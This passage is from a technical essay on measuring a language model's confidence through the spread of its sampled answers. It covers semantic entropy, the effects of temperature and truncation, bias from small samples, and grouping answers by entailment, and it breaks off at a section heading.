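# Sampling dispersion and semantic entropy as measures of a language model's credence

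## What a credence is and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece by a random draw, so asking the same question twice may produce two different answers. Researchers use this variation to measure uncertainty: they ask a question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute a score from how widely the answers spread over the groups. Semantic entropy is the best-known score of this kind. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) computed it from ten answers per question and used it to flag answers that a model was likely to have made up.

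Suppose a user asks a model in ten separate conversations which city a certain person was born in. The model answers "Graz" four times, "Graz, Austria" twice, "Vienna" twice, "Austria" once and "I'm not sure" once. Six of the ten answers name Graz. Whether the model is therefore 60% confident that the person was born there depends on what "confident" means and on how the model produced the answers.

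### Two readings of credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. To have a 50% credence that it will rain is to be 50% confident that it will rain, as Lennertz (2025) explains in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a credence is. It may be something theorists posit to help explain what people do, a basic state of mind, or a thought about probability, such as the belief that a parcel has a 50% chance of having arrived. The last two views both treat credences as real mental states, so they differ more from the first view than from each other.

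*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates the divide with a man named Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist explains the trip by saying that Franz wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. Mentalists hold that this belief is a real state of Franz that helps cause the trip and, like an electron, is hard to observe directly. According to behaviourists, talk of the belief only redescribes a pattern in what Franz does.

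The precise form of the behaviourist reading goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences among possible acts are consistent enough (for example, whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then a single credence function, together with a utility function, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. On this reading, the agent's credences are the numbers that the credence function assigns. Roughly, someone who will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the woman was born in Graz has a credence of 0.6 that she was.

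Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, and one of their arguments is important for language models. They argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, a model's repeated answers could be evidence of a credence without being the credence.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence have the mentalist reading in mind. These researchers support their claims with confidence reports and answer frequencies, whereas a behaviourist would need consistent choices. They also hope that confidence will give insight into a model's processing, which a mere construct from choices could not do. Keeling and Street thought it plausible that models have confidence in this sense, but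 they found the evidence inconclusive and doubted that current techniques would measure it.

Two experiments have since added evidence, one for each reading. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They averaged the network's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, took the difference, and added or subtracted that difference while the network processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence. This is close to the evidence a mentalist wants, which is an inner quantity that changes behaviour when someone changes it. But the researchers sorted the questions by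 the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the quantity they altered may be partly a readiness to abstain.

On the behaviourist side, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number between 0 and 1 could explain all 16 responses to a case. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the responses accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the rest. The figure was much lower for weaker models. So the choices of strong models are consistent in roughly the way Savage's theory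 requires, at least on yes-or-no questions.

Neither experiment measured how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats a question. A credence of 0.6 in an answer, on either reading, also does not by itself lead to giving that answer six times in ten. A person who is 60% sure the answer is Graz, and who wants to be right, will say "Graz" every time, because no other answer is more likely to be right. To explain why a model's answers vary, we need to look at how the model produces them.

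### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns every token into a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions, where tokens that occur in similar contexts lie close together. A long series of processing blocks, the transformer, then refines these vectors so that each reflects its token's relations to the others. From the final vectors the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function converts the logits $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

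$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i}}$$

In a vocabulary of only two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in a vast quantity of text. The probabilities are primarily estimates of how a text continues.

The network itself produces only this list of probabilities. A separate step then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. In Keeling and Street's example, the question is who directed the film *Fight Club*. The sampling step may pick "David", and the network, given the question followed by "David", may then assign most of its probability to "Fincher". The process repeats until the sampling step picks a special end token or the text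 reaches a preset length, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*.

The probability of a complete answer can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Suppose the network gives "Graz" probability 0.6 as the first token. After "Graz", it gives the end token 2/3 and a comma 1/3, and after the comma, "Austria" and then the end token are certain. The answer "Graz" then has probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and "Graz, Austria" has probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Both answers name the same city and differ only in phrasing, but the calculation treats the choice of phrasing the same way as the choice of city.

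These products must add up to 1 to form a proper distribution over answers. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that even when the probabilities at every step add up to 1, the total over all finite texts can be less than 1, because some of the probability goes to texts that never end. For example, if a model stops with probability 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on, half of its probability goes to endless texts. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that no probability is lost this way if the successive chances of stopping have an infinite sum. In practice, the preset length limit cuts off any answer that would otherwise go on forever.

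With the prompt and sampling settings fixed, a model has a definite answer distribution. (One such setting is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the model samples each token.) Asking the same question repeatedly draws answers from this distribution, and their frequencies approach its probabilities as the number of draws grows. With only ten draws, the frequencies can easily differ from the probabilities. A model that gives Graz a probability of 0.6 will name it exactly six times in only about a quarter of ten-answer batches.

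Sampling repeatedly is often the only practical way to estimate a model's distribution over answers. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, each sample consists of a reasoning trace and a final answer. The probability of "Graz" is then a sum over every trace that could end in "Graz", and there are far too many of these to list.

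Shannon entropy puts a number on how spread out such a distribution is. For answers $y$ with probabilities $p(y)$,

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, one that splits evenly between two answers has 1 bit, and one that splits 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this quantity as the starting point for sampling-based scores. Semantic entropy is the same quantity computed after grouping answers that have the same meaning.

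### Three ways to assign a confidence

Keeling and Street group the usual techniques for measuring a model's credence into three kinds. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is that, for example, David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and record 0.75 if it replies "75%". The second is to ask the model whether the statement that Fincher directed the film is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True". The third uses the spread of repeated answers. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher assigns it a confidence of about 95% in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the researcher assigns it about 40%.

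Some authors divide the signals slightly differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, treats verbal hedges as separate from stated percentages. Token probabilities can be used only if the provider reveals them, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that often the only options are asking the model for its confidence and sampling its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues studied it, so they estimated the entropy from counts of answers alone.

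The three techniques agree only loosely, though they should roughly agree if they all measured one underlying credence. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the model's stated confidence and the confidence computed from its token probabilities correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each also helped to predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

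The sampling technique rests on its own, usually unstated, assumption that the probability with which a model produces an answer equals its credence that the answer is correct. Someone who infers 60% confidence because six of ten sampled answers agree is making this assumption. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call it sampling faithfulness in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, and they stress that the probability of producing an answer and the credence in it differ by definition. The answers vary because the model samples tokens at random, whereas a credence expresses uncertainty about the world.

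### How researchers judge a confidence score

Most studies test whether the scores are useful without testing the assumption. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and assigns 40% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the same model gets 70% right in geography and 10% in chemistry, with equally many questions in each, its 40% confidence is accurate overall but 30 points too low in geography and 30 points too high in chemistry.

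The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, which calibration does not measure. If two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does a constant credence of 40%.

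The spread of answers can do well by both measures. Matta and colleagues compared the three techniques on factual questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, drawing 16 answers to each question. Agreement among the answers reached an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two, and its calibration error was about a third of theirs. But the agreement scores violated a basic rule of probability. The researchers took two-step questions and also asked the second step of each on its own, supplying the answer to the first. Getting the whole question right entails getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole question should never be higher than confidence in the second step. It was higher in 31% of cases, so either the model's credences are incoherent or its answer frequencies are not its credences.

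A score can predict a model's errors very well without describing any state of the model, so its usefulness doesn't show that it measures a credence. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

### Drawing, grouping and scoring

The measured spread of answers also depends on three operations outside the network's computation of token probabilities. Drawing selects tokens at random according to those probabilities and the sampling settings, and is repeated for a chosen number of answers. Grouping puts together answers that mean the same, using a simple string comparison, a second model, or the original model in a separate run with a different prompt. Scoring turns the groups into a number, such as an entropy or the vote share, which is the share of answers in the largest group. In the birthplace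 example, comparing answers letter by letter gives a vote share of 0.4, for "Graz". Merging "Graz" with "Graz, Austria" gives 0.6 for the same ten answers.

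## How sampling settings shape the spread of answers

The spread of a model's answers usually depends on both the trained network's token probabilities and the settings of the software that samples from them. Users choose these settings, so with the same network and question, one user can get ten identical answers and another can get several different ones.

### Temperature and truncation

The most familiar setting is temperature, a positive number $T$ by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax function:

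$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any other value has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, and squaring gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the power is 1/2, and taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The entropy is 0.51 bits at temperature 0.5, 1.16 bits at 1 and 1.47 bits at 2. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and at very high temperatures all tokens become almost equally likely.

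Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. The software then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities. In the example, top-k with $k = 2$ and top-p with $p = 0.8$ both drop the third token and leave the others with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. With $p = 0.5$, only the top token remains, so every draw gives the same result. Even $p = 0.95$ makes any token with a probability above 0.95 certain.

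These settings can change what researchers conclude about a model. *HACK* (2025) used semantic entropy to find hallucinations that Mistral's models produce with apparent certainty, and found more of them at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1. Temperature also affects how well the spread detects errors. In one set of tests in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's detection score was 0.548 at temperature 0.3, 0.699 at temperature 1 and 0.773 at temperature 1.4. The margins of error at 1 and 1.4 overlap, but 0.3 was clearly worse, probably because at low temperatures a model gives the same answer every time to many questions, so semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

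### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Lowering the temperature $T$ sharpens the token probabilities, but the resulting distribution over whole answers differs from the one obtained by raising each answer's probability to the power $1/T$. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves this and calls the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and two-token answers. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the network picks *a* again with probability 0.9, and after *b*, both tokens are equally likely. The answers *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, so the two that begin with *b* total 0.40. Sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces that total to 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers and rescaling reduces it to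 0.213, because the total is split between two small probabilities and squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more. If *ba* and *bb* were two phrasings of the same answer, sharpening whole answers would give that answer a lower probability just because it has two phrasings.

The difference comes from the rescaling. With temperature, the software rescales at every token, whereas sharpening whole answers requires rescaling only once, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains. Write $\alpha$ for $1/T$ and $p(y)$ for the probability of a complete answer $y$. Temperature then gives the answer the probability on the left below, and whole-answer sharpening gives it the one on the right:

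$$\frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t} \qquad\qquad \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a single constant, while each $Z_t$ depends on the text up to that token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the two distributions agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every possible answer, which is rarely true. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the gap at each token as a factor that reflects how probable the continuations are likely to be. The gap disappears at the final token because there is no continuation left.

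Lowering the temperature can even widen the spread of final answers. Suppose a model reasons before it answers the question about the person's birthplace, and it is equally likely to start on either of two lines of reasoning. One line ends in "Graz" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, and otherwise both end in "Vienna", so the overall probability of "Graz" is 0.60. At temperature 0.5 the two lines are still equally likely, but they now end in "Graz" with probabilities 0.99 and 0.16. The ending of each line is more predictable, but the overall probability of "Graz" falls to 0.57, which makes the final answer slightly less predictable.

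Truncation also works token by token. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) note in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that the repeated rescaling can make a less desirable text more likely than a better one. In their experiments, though, the token-by-token methods came close enough to the whole-text versions to control the average quality of the output. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods for sharpening the distribution over whole answers fail to sample it accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

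### Whether temperature 1 is the natural setting

Keeling and Street argue against inferring credences from answer frequencies because the frequencies depend on these settings. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights. Changing the temperature changes the answer frequencies but leaves the weights the same. Truncation also affects the frequencies, and top-p sampling with $p$ close to 0 almost guarantees that the answers agree. A frequency of 60% therefore can't reliably indicate a credence of 60%, because another user with different settings could get 40% or 95% from the same model.

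They also reply that one combination of settings isn't arbitrary. Training typically uses a temperature of 1, and top-p sampling with $p = 1$ removes no tokens. With these settings, the software draws each token with exactly the probability the network learned to give it.

A temperature of 1 is special only because training adjusted the weights to make the probabilities at that temperature predict text. If an engineer doubled all of a network's logits, a temperature of 2 would give the original probabilities. Sampling at any temperature other than the one used in training changes the distribution the network learned.

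The network's estimates of how a text continues can still be poor. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared the words that models produced with the words that about 40 people chose to continue the same passage. They measured the gap by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, partly because each half was small. Without truncation, GPT-2 differed from the human group by 0.64 at temperature 1, the training temperature, and by 0.61 at temperature 0.5. So sampling at the training temperature did not reproduce human variation, and lowering the temperature reduced the gap only slightly.

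The reply is harder to apply to models trained in more than one stage. Developers usually train a base model only to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer or that pass a test. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a developer samples those answers at temperature 0.6, "the temperature used in training" is 1 for the first stage and 0.6 for the second, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

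The later training also changes what the distribution is for. Tan and colleagues set out the usual target of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $r(y)$ is the reward, the target probability is

$$p_{+}(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward for the more likely one is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ its target probability is 0.80, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it is 0.99. Drawing at temperature 1 would reproduce either figure faithfully, but both are compromises between predicting text and earning reward, and a developer decided how sharp they should be. Unlike a user's temperature, though, the effect of $\beta$ ends up in the weights. The reply therefore still identifies the setting that reads out the tuned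 network's own distribution, but it can no longer appeal to the fact that training fitted this distribution to text.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested which temperature works best for three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fitted one temperature for each model on a separate set of questions, for example by maximising the probability of the tokens in the reference answers. The fitted temperatures gave better calibrated confidence than fixed temperatures such as 0.5 and 1, and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature 1 could still reveal a model's credences, since those credences could be too high, as people's often are. But a researcher who adjusts the temperature until confidence matches accuracy can't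 use the match as evidence that the answer frequencies are credences.

Models are often used at different settings from those used to measure their uncertainty. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, followed a common practice in this research: they computed uncertainty from answers drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, but judged whether the model was right from a separate answer drawn at 0.1. At 0.1, a model will often give the same answer almost every time. The spread at temperature 1 helps predict whether the answer drawn at 0.1 is wrong, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves at that setting.

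Keeling and Street think that sampling at temperature 1 removes the distortion, but they say there is still no positive reason to expect a model's credences to show up in how often it gives each answer.

### What ten answers can show

Even with ideal settings, a researcher sees only a sample from the answer distribution. If an answer has probability $q$, its share of $n$ independent draws has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For a probability of 0.6 and ten draws, this is about 0.15, so shares from 0.3 to 0.9 would be unsurprising. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Ten draws will also often miss a rare answer. An answer with probability 0.05 has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of not appearing.

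Small samples also make models look more certain than they are. If a model splits evenly between two answers, the more common answer in a batch of ten will have a 62% share on average, because chance usually favours one side. The measured vote share therefore tends to be too high, and the measured entropy tends to be too low. With two draws from the same even split, the answers agree half the time, giving an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

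A standard approximation gives the size of this bias. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of answer $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ its share of the sample. The shares are right on average, but the function $-p \ln p$ curves downwards, so errors in either direction reduce the average entropy. Expanding the function to second order gives

$$E[\hat{H}] - H \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_i)}{2p_i} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_i}{2n} = -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

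for $K$ possible answers, after any grouping by meaning. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With five possible answers and ten draws, the estimate is too low by about 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits. The approximation is rough when $K$ is close to $n$, and in practice nobody knows $K$. The bias also differs between questions. It is largest where a model has many possible answers, so it shrinks the difference between questions on which the model is undecided and questions on which it is nearly settled.

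McCabe and colleagues measured the effect in five instruction-tuned models by comparing estimates from ten answers with a reference based on 100. The simple estimate was too low on average. They point out that ten draws can easily miss a meaning. Even with only five meanings, whose probabilities are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest appears on average less than once in ten draws.

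Their correction builds on a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. It estimates the total probability of unseen answers from the share of sampled answers that appear only once. In the birthplace example, after "Graz" and "Graz, Austria" are merged, the ten answers form groups of six, two, one and one. Two of the ten answers are alone in their group, so the method assigns about 20% of the probability to unseen answers. An established estimator by Chao and Shen reduces the observed shares accordingly and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed. This raises the entropy estimate from 1.57 to 2.05 bits.

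McCabe and colleagues' version also uses how similar the answers are in meaning to estimate how many meanings exist. On a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error, which had ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across models, to between 0.69 and 0.83. The improvement was smaller on questions that require combining several facts, where the simple estimate was already much closer. The correction can also overshoot when a very rare meaning happens to appear early, because its estimate then includes many more like it.

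McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with little bias may vary a lot from sample to sample. Their method balances bias against this variation. In simulations with ten draws from 72 known distributions, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible categories than draws.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, deliberately generate answers with different meanings, which ordinary sampling finds only by chance. Their method takes one answer, finds the words that matter most to its meaning, replaces them with likely alternatives and lets the model continue from there. This makes unusual meanings appear too often, so the method weights each answer by its probability under the model divided by its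 probability under the altered procedure. It needs access to the model's token probabilities.

The number of samples needed depends on the task. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a model write formal specifications for 161 programming tasks and grouped the equivalent ones. The average semantic entropy was 1.44 bits with five samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50, and it was still rising. Five samples can show at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, so they could not have revealed the later figures. For programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) found that entropy rose from 1.22 bits with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. Short factual questions usually have fewer plausible answers and need fewer samples.

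Finding only the most common answer can take few samples or very many, depending on the gap between the leading answers. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), methods that count one vote per sample needed a number of samples that grew roughly with the inverse square of this gap. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore required about four times as many samples. For a method that used a distribution over answers from each sample instead of a single vote, the same change required only about 1.7 times as many.

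### Rewording the question

An answer distribution depends on both the model and the prompt. Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and when asked whether it is true that he did. The two questions are equivalent, so a credence in the proposition should be the same in both cases.

Some of this instability is only in the choice of words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. A model might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of an urgent response stays at 0.60. In Dixon's experiments with two models, estimates based on grouped phrases remained largely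 stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but they still depended on the order in which the prompt presented the same evidence.

Other changes to a prompt affect which meanings can appear in the answers. If the birthplace question ended with an instruction to name a single city, "Austria" and "I'm not sure" would probably disappear. The spread would then shrink, even though the instruction adds no information about the person.

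A researcher could ask the question in many wordings and pool the answers. The result would depend less on any one prompt, but it would still depend on which wordings the researcher chose and how they were weighted. Temperature 1's link to training is at least a reason to treat it as the natural setting, and there is no similar reason to favour any one wording. Keeling and Street briefly consider a pooled measure of this kind and conclude that it would need its own theoretical justification.

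### Near-certain tokens and scattered answers

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, seems to show a spread in small models' answers that is absent from their token probabilities. Mudgal tested models with fewer than three billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, the average entropy per token was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. Yet five sampled answers to the same question often disagreed. On one question with the correct answer B, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered D with a measured token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, which is a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal concludes that the model is confident about each token but uncertain about the answer.

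The sampling settings rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which all five letters come from the distribution that had almost no entropy. Mudgal reports that every token in the short answers had a probability above 0.999. The experiments used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$, which would have removed every alternative to such a token, so all five samples would have been D. Even at temperature 1 without truncation, the chance of drawing three or more letters other than D in five samples would be about one in 100 million.

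A mismatch between the probabilities the software reports and those it samples from doesn't explain the result either. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that such software usually reports the probabilities for temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose. Sampling at 0.7 would have made the draws even more predictable than those probabilities imply. Averaging couldn't have hidden even one token with 1 bit of entropy, because in a 120-token answer it would have raised the average to 0.008 bits, which would not round to 0.000.

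The token counts suggest a different explanation. Single answers used between 2 and 120 tokens, while the procedure with five samples typically used around 640 tokens per question, which is five times the limit of 128 tokens per answer. Some of those tokens may have come from a larger model that took over uncertain questions, but the match suggests that the samples were long texts cut off at the limit. The program then had to extract a letter from each text, so the variation could have come from what the model wrote before it reached a letter or from how the program extracted it.

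Another of Mudgal's examples suggests that the extraction contributed. The paper reports a semantic entropy of 1.371 bits for a yes-or-no question, but two groups can give at most 1 bit. With five samples, the only split that gives 1.371 is three, one and one, so at least one sample must have been grouped as neither yes nor no.

The spread still helped decide which questions to pass to a larger model. With one pair of models, this raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on two sets of science questions, though the tests used only 20 to 50 questions per set and much of the gain came from the larger model's quality. But the near-zero entropy and the scattered letters appear to describe different texts, so the comparison doesn't show that the same answer was certain token by token and uncertain as a whole. To test that, Mudgal would need to record the token probabilities within the five sampled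 texts and find where the texts first diverge.

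## Which answers count as the same

After sampling the answers, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which ones mean the same thing. The ten birthplace answers were "Graz" (four), "Graz, Austria" (two), "Vienna" (two), "Austria" (one) and "I'm not sure" (one). Comparing exact strings gives five groups and an entropy of 1.47 nats. Comparing cities gives four groups and 1.09 nats, and comparing countries gives two groups and 0.33 nats.

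### Grouping by entailment

The usual rule comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy. Two answers mean the same, on this rule, if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass the test. A bare "Paris" isn't a statement and entails nothing by itself, so the algorithm attaches the question to every answer before comparing them. It then works as follows:

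1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The algorithm compares the next answer with the first member of an existing group. An entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, reads the older answer followed by the newer one and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".
3. The entailment model reads the two answers again in the opposite order.
4. If the output is "entailment" both times, the new answer joins the group. Otherwise the algorithm tries the next group, and an answer that fits no group starts its own.
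5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every answer has a group.

Suppose the birthplace answers arrive in the order listed above. "Graz" starts a group. Being born in Graz, Austria, entails being born in Graz, and the reverse also holds given that Graz is in Austria, so "Graz, Austria" joins. "Vienna" contradicts "Graz" and starts another group. Being born in Graz entails being born in Austria, but not the other way round, so "Austria" gets its own group. So does "I'm not sure", which entails nothing about the birthplace. The groups have six, two, one and one members, and the entropy is

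$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.2\ln 0.2 - 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 1.09 \text{ nats,}$$

or 1.57 bits.

Comparing every pair of the ten answers would take 45 comparisons, each in two directions. The algorithm usually needs far fewer, because it compares each new answer with only the first member of each group. On trivia questions, ten answers from the largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still groups answers in this way. Some of its experiments shorten each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total, which could hide a difference near the end of two long answers.

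To check the rule, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. The entailment model's output matched their labels for 92.7% of samples on trivia questions and about 95% on questions about a passage. At a temperature of 1.5, the match on 100 hand-labelled cases was only 61%, because many answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage. Sampling settings therefore also affect how reliably the rule groups answers.

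### Why the groups can depend on the order

An equivalence relation has three properties. Everything stands in the relation to itself (reflexivity). If *a* stands in it to *b*, then *b* stands in it to *a* (symmetry). If *a* stands in it to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* stands in it to *c* (transitivity). It divides a set into groups so that each member belongs to exactly one. "Born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation, but "born within five years of" isn't transitive, because people born in 1900 and 1910 are both within five years of someone born in 1905 but not of each other.

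*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a classification of uncertainty methods, notes that methods with hard groups make the strongest assumption about how answers compare, which is that the comparison is yes-or-no, symmetric and transitive. Checking entailment in both directions guarantees symmetry but not transitivity. Perfect mutual entailment would be transitive, but a learned judge only reports whether two answers are close enough in meaning, and two answers can each be close enough to a third without being close enough to each other.

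Suppose a judge scores pairs of answers from 0 to 1 and counts any score above 0.5 as the same meaning. It gives 0.8 to "Graz" and "Graz, Austria", 0.6 to "Graz, Austria" and "Austria", and 0.3 to "Graz" and "Austria". The result then depends on which of these answers comes first:

- If "Graz" comes first, "Graz, Austria" joins it and "Austria" doesn't. The entropy of all ten answers is 1.09 nats.
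- If "Graz, Austria" comes first, both of the others join it. The group has seven members and the entropy is 0.80.
- If "Austria" comes first, "Graz, Austria" joins it and "Graz" starts its own group. The entropy is 1.28.

With the ten answers in random order, these outcomes have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order of comparison, but they noticed no problem when they inspected the outputs. That is plausible for short answers that fall into two or three clear groups. Longer answers can partly overlap, which gives a judge more chances to be inconsistent.

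Later methods deal with the problem in different ways. *Propaganda AI* (2025), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, treats the relation as transitive. *HEDGE* (2025) merges any answers connected by a chain of matches, so the order no longer matters, but one false match can join two large groups. If six differently worded answers name Graz and two name Vienna, the judge must keep 12 pairs apart. With an independent 5% chance of error on each pair, the chance of at least one false match is 46%. *HEDGE* adds a filter for contradictions that should catch some of these errors. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which groups answers by the whole pattern of similarities and so depends less on any one judgement.

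A rule that labels each answer separately, and counts answers as the same when their labels match, can't fail in this way, because "has the same label as" is always an equivalence relation. Dixon uses such a rule, assigning each phrase to one of a list of states fixed in advance. But someone has to write the list, and an open-ended question may have answers that nobody anticipated.

### Merging groups never raises entropy

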